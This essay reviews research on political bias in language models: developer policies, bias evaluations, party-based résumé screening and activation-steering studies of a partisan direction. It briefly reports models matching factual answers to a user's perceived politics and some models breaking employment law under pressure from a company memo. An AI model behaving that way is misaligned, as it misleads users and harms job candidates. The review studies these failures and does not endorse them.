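Developers publish more about how models should discuss politics than about how they should treat people who have political views. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) forbids hateful content about protected groups, listed as "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." Under that rule, the model should refuse to put "no white people" in an advertisement for a roommate, but a nearby example has it write an advertisement that says "no parents". These examples don't establish whether it should write "no Republicans".

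The same document bars the model from helping to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. An earlier version also contained a general rule called "Uphold fairness", according to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Such a rule could cover a candidate's party, depending on how OpenAI applies it in training.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists "political freedom" and "equal and fair treatment of all individuals" among the values that Claude should weigh against others. Claude should also give balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but a business using the model can switch this off, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. This default concerns what Claude writes about politics. Equal treatment is more relevant to a rejected applicant, but the wording of that value doesn't mention party.

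Both companies also test their models for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describe the methods:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | About 500 questions on 100 topics |
| What changes | The political side the request comes from | The slant of the question, in five steps from strongly liberal to strongly conservative |
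| What the grading model looks for | Equally helpful answers, opposing views, refusals | Dismissing the user, amplifying the user's slant, voicing opinions, one-sided coverage, refusals |
| Same request, user's party changed | Not described | Not described |
| Same résumé, candidate's party changed | Not described | Not described |

These tests vary the request rather than the user. A slanted question reveals something about the person asking it, and OpenAI's test checks whether the answer belittles that person. But the user's apparent politics change along with the request, so the test can't show whether two users would get different help with the same task.

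On Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with its grades 92% of the time on a sample. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even when one had not engaged with the request. Using its own grader, OpenAI found that GPT-5 had about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions made answers less neutral than strongly worded conservative ones did.

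A good score on such a test doesn't guarantee equal treatment of users. Grok 4 was near the top of Anthropic's ranking, but Timoneda later found that Grok 4.3 agreed with strong conservatives about abortion and not with strong liberals. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the versions differ, but they show why a developer's test of requests can't replace a test of users or candidates.

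Different policies could still plausibly explain why models treat users differently, since a developer can decide whether its model gives opinions on abortion at all. They explain the 2023 résumé results less convincingly. Anthropic reports training Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, after Veldanda and colleagues had tested both the first Claude and Claude 2, so something else must have reduced the gap between those two versions. Political pressure on developers has also focused on the politics of models' answers. For example, Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

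### Following the user or the employer

Post-training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. This could train a model to infer its user's beliefs and match its answers to them. These inferences can be based on little evidence. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* reports that models were more likely to give conservative answers to factual questions when the user seemed older, and liberal answers when the user seemed younger.

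In résumé screening the user is the employer, so the same habit would lead a model to reject candidates it predicts the employer will dislike. One of Alpaca's continuations in the 2023 experiment fits this, describing Republican membership as a possible conflict of interest "for some employers". HireWatch also showed that some models will break employment law under pressure from a company memo.

However, the 2023 prompts gave no information about the employer. Inferred employer preferences could explain the first Claude's results only if the model assumed a Democratic employer for construction jobs as well as for teaching. Karvonen and Marks's results also count somewhat against this explanation. If models were inferring each company's preferences, the race and gender gaps should have varied in direction between Meta, General Motors and Palantir, but the direction was the same at all three.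 Models might still treat those companies as similar but treat a campaign office or a church differently.

Models may also exaggerate what a partisan employer wants. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which GPT-4o mini played Democrats and Republicans based on survey data. With full descriptions of their politics, the simulated people were more hostile to the other party than real survey respondents. Removing only the lines about how they felt towards the parties reduced their hostility to the real level. When the researchers removed all the political descriptions, 46% of the simulated Democrats and 22% of the simulated Republicans were willing to follow someone from the other party, compared with 33% and 20% of real users. Both simulated figures were much lower with the full descriptions.

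If a recruiter tells a model that the company is "proudly progressive," the model might therefore penalize Republicans more than the recruiter would have. An audit could easily test this by sending the same résumés with three descriptions of the employer: one progressive, one conservative and one that doesn't mention politics. If the party gap reverses between the progressive and conservative descriptions, the model is following the employer's stated politics. If Republicans do worse under all three, the gap has another cause.

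### Party as information about the candidate

A model might instead treat the mention of a party in an application as evidence that the applicant has poor judgement or lacks professionalism, or, if the mention describes campaign work, that the applicant has useful experience. Whether employers may rely on such inferences is a separate legal and ethical question.

Poor judgement alone can't explain why the first Claude treated the two parties so differently. The model would also have to link the parties with different traits, which again makes training text part of the explanation.

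Another possibility is that the models used party as a clue to occupation. They were classifying résumés as teaching, IT or construction, and American teachers are more often Democrats than Republicans. A model relying on that fact should have been less likely to classify Republicans as teachers, whether or not they really taught. This doesn't fit GPT-3.5's published figures, which suggest that it classified fewer Republicans as teachers among real teachers but more among everyone else. It doesn't fit the first Claude either, which favoured Democrats in construction too.

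Evidence from other attributes suggests that models fill in missing information about a person with assumptions about the person's group, which economists call statistical discrimination. In Wang and colleagues' study, the post-trained models marked down women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more when a profile gave no work experience. If party works in the same way, the gap should be largest for short résumés and shrink as references, results and years of experience are added.

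Researchers can also look for the inference inside a model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction in several models' activations that corresponds to expertise, and used it while the models screened 111 résumés for an IT job. Pushing the activations along this direction changed hiring outcomes in every model. Accepted candidates had higher expertise scores on average in Google's Gemma models, but rejected candidates often scored higher in Llama 3 8B, so an internal measure of expertise doesn't always match the decision. Researchers could add a line stating the candidate's party to the same résumés, then test whether it lowers the expertise score and whether correcting the score removes the party gap in hiring decisions.

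### A partisan direction inside a model

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a model represents party. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the model's activations at each of its 32 layers. For each layer, Tam used a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the author's party from the activations.

The probe separated the parties poorly in the early layers but well by layer 14. Tam chose layer 18 for the main experiment because the signal was stable there and a change could still affect later layers. A randomly chosen Republican tweet lies further along the probe's direction than a randomly chosen Democratic tweet 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model for each author's party, it was right only 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets have no political content,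 but the model's activations evidently contain more information about party than its answers do.

Tam then altered the activations while the model was writing. With *h* as the activation at layer 18 and *w* as the partisan direction, with length one, the two changes were:

removing the direction: *h*′ = *h* − ⟨*h*, *w*⟩*w*

steering along it: *h*′ = *h* + *αw*

A negative *α* steers the model towards the Democratic side and a positive *α* towards the Republican side. Tam tried this on 150 political prompts. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model wrote about an equitable way to provide care when steered left and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It also attributed apparently invented quotations to real politicians of the matching party.

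Steering also changed the model's answers to some prompts without explicit political content. Asked for good places to move to, it suggested Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice about buying a car hardly changed. This is relevant to hiring because it suggests that the direction can affect some, though not all, recommendations on subjects that aren't openly political.

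The control was imperfect, since even when steered right, the model still produced a warning that repealing Obamacare would raise costs for sick people. Removing the direction didn't reliably produce neutral text either. After the removal, the output described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the model may represent party along several directions, or that later layers rebuild what the edit removed.

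Tam's experiment shows that one small model contains information about party and that steering the model along the corresponding internal direction changes its text. This only partly supports Tam's conclusion that models infer a user's party and tailor their answers to it. The people who wrote the tweets were not users of the model, and no user stated a party. The model also did not choose between candidates. A direction can change the output when a researcher steers strongly along it but still have little effect in ordinary use.

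The direction may also represent something other than party membership. Tam broke it down into narrower components, and the most recognisable ones responded to talking points, such as Republican attacks on the tax authorities or Democratic appeals to voting rights. A résumé line about volunteering for a party contains no talking points, so it might activate the direction only weakly.

A hiring version of the experiment would be straightforward with an open model that has a party gap. Researchers would first check whether the Democratic and Republican versions of a résumé differ along the partisan direction. They would then remove that direction and see whether the gap shrinks, and repeat the test with a random direction to check whether any similar edit has the same effect. Karvonen and Marks found their direction for race by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. When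 Tam tried that method for party, the resulting direction ranked the Republican tweet higher only 71.5% of the time, so Karvonen and Marks's remedy for race and gender bias might need a better-trained direction to work on party.
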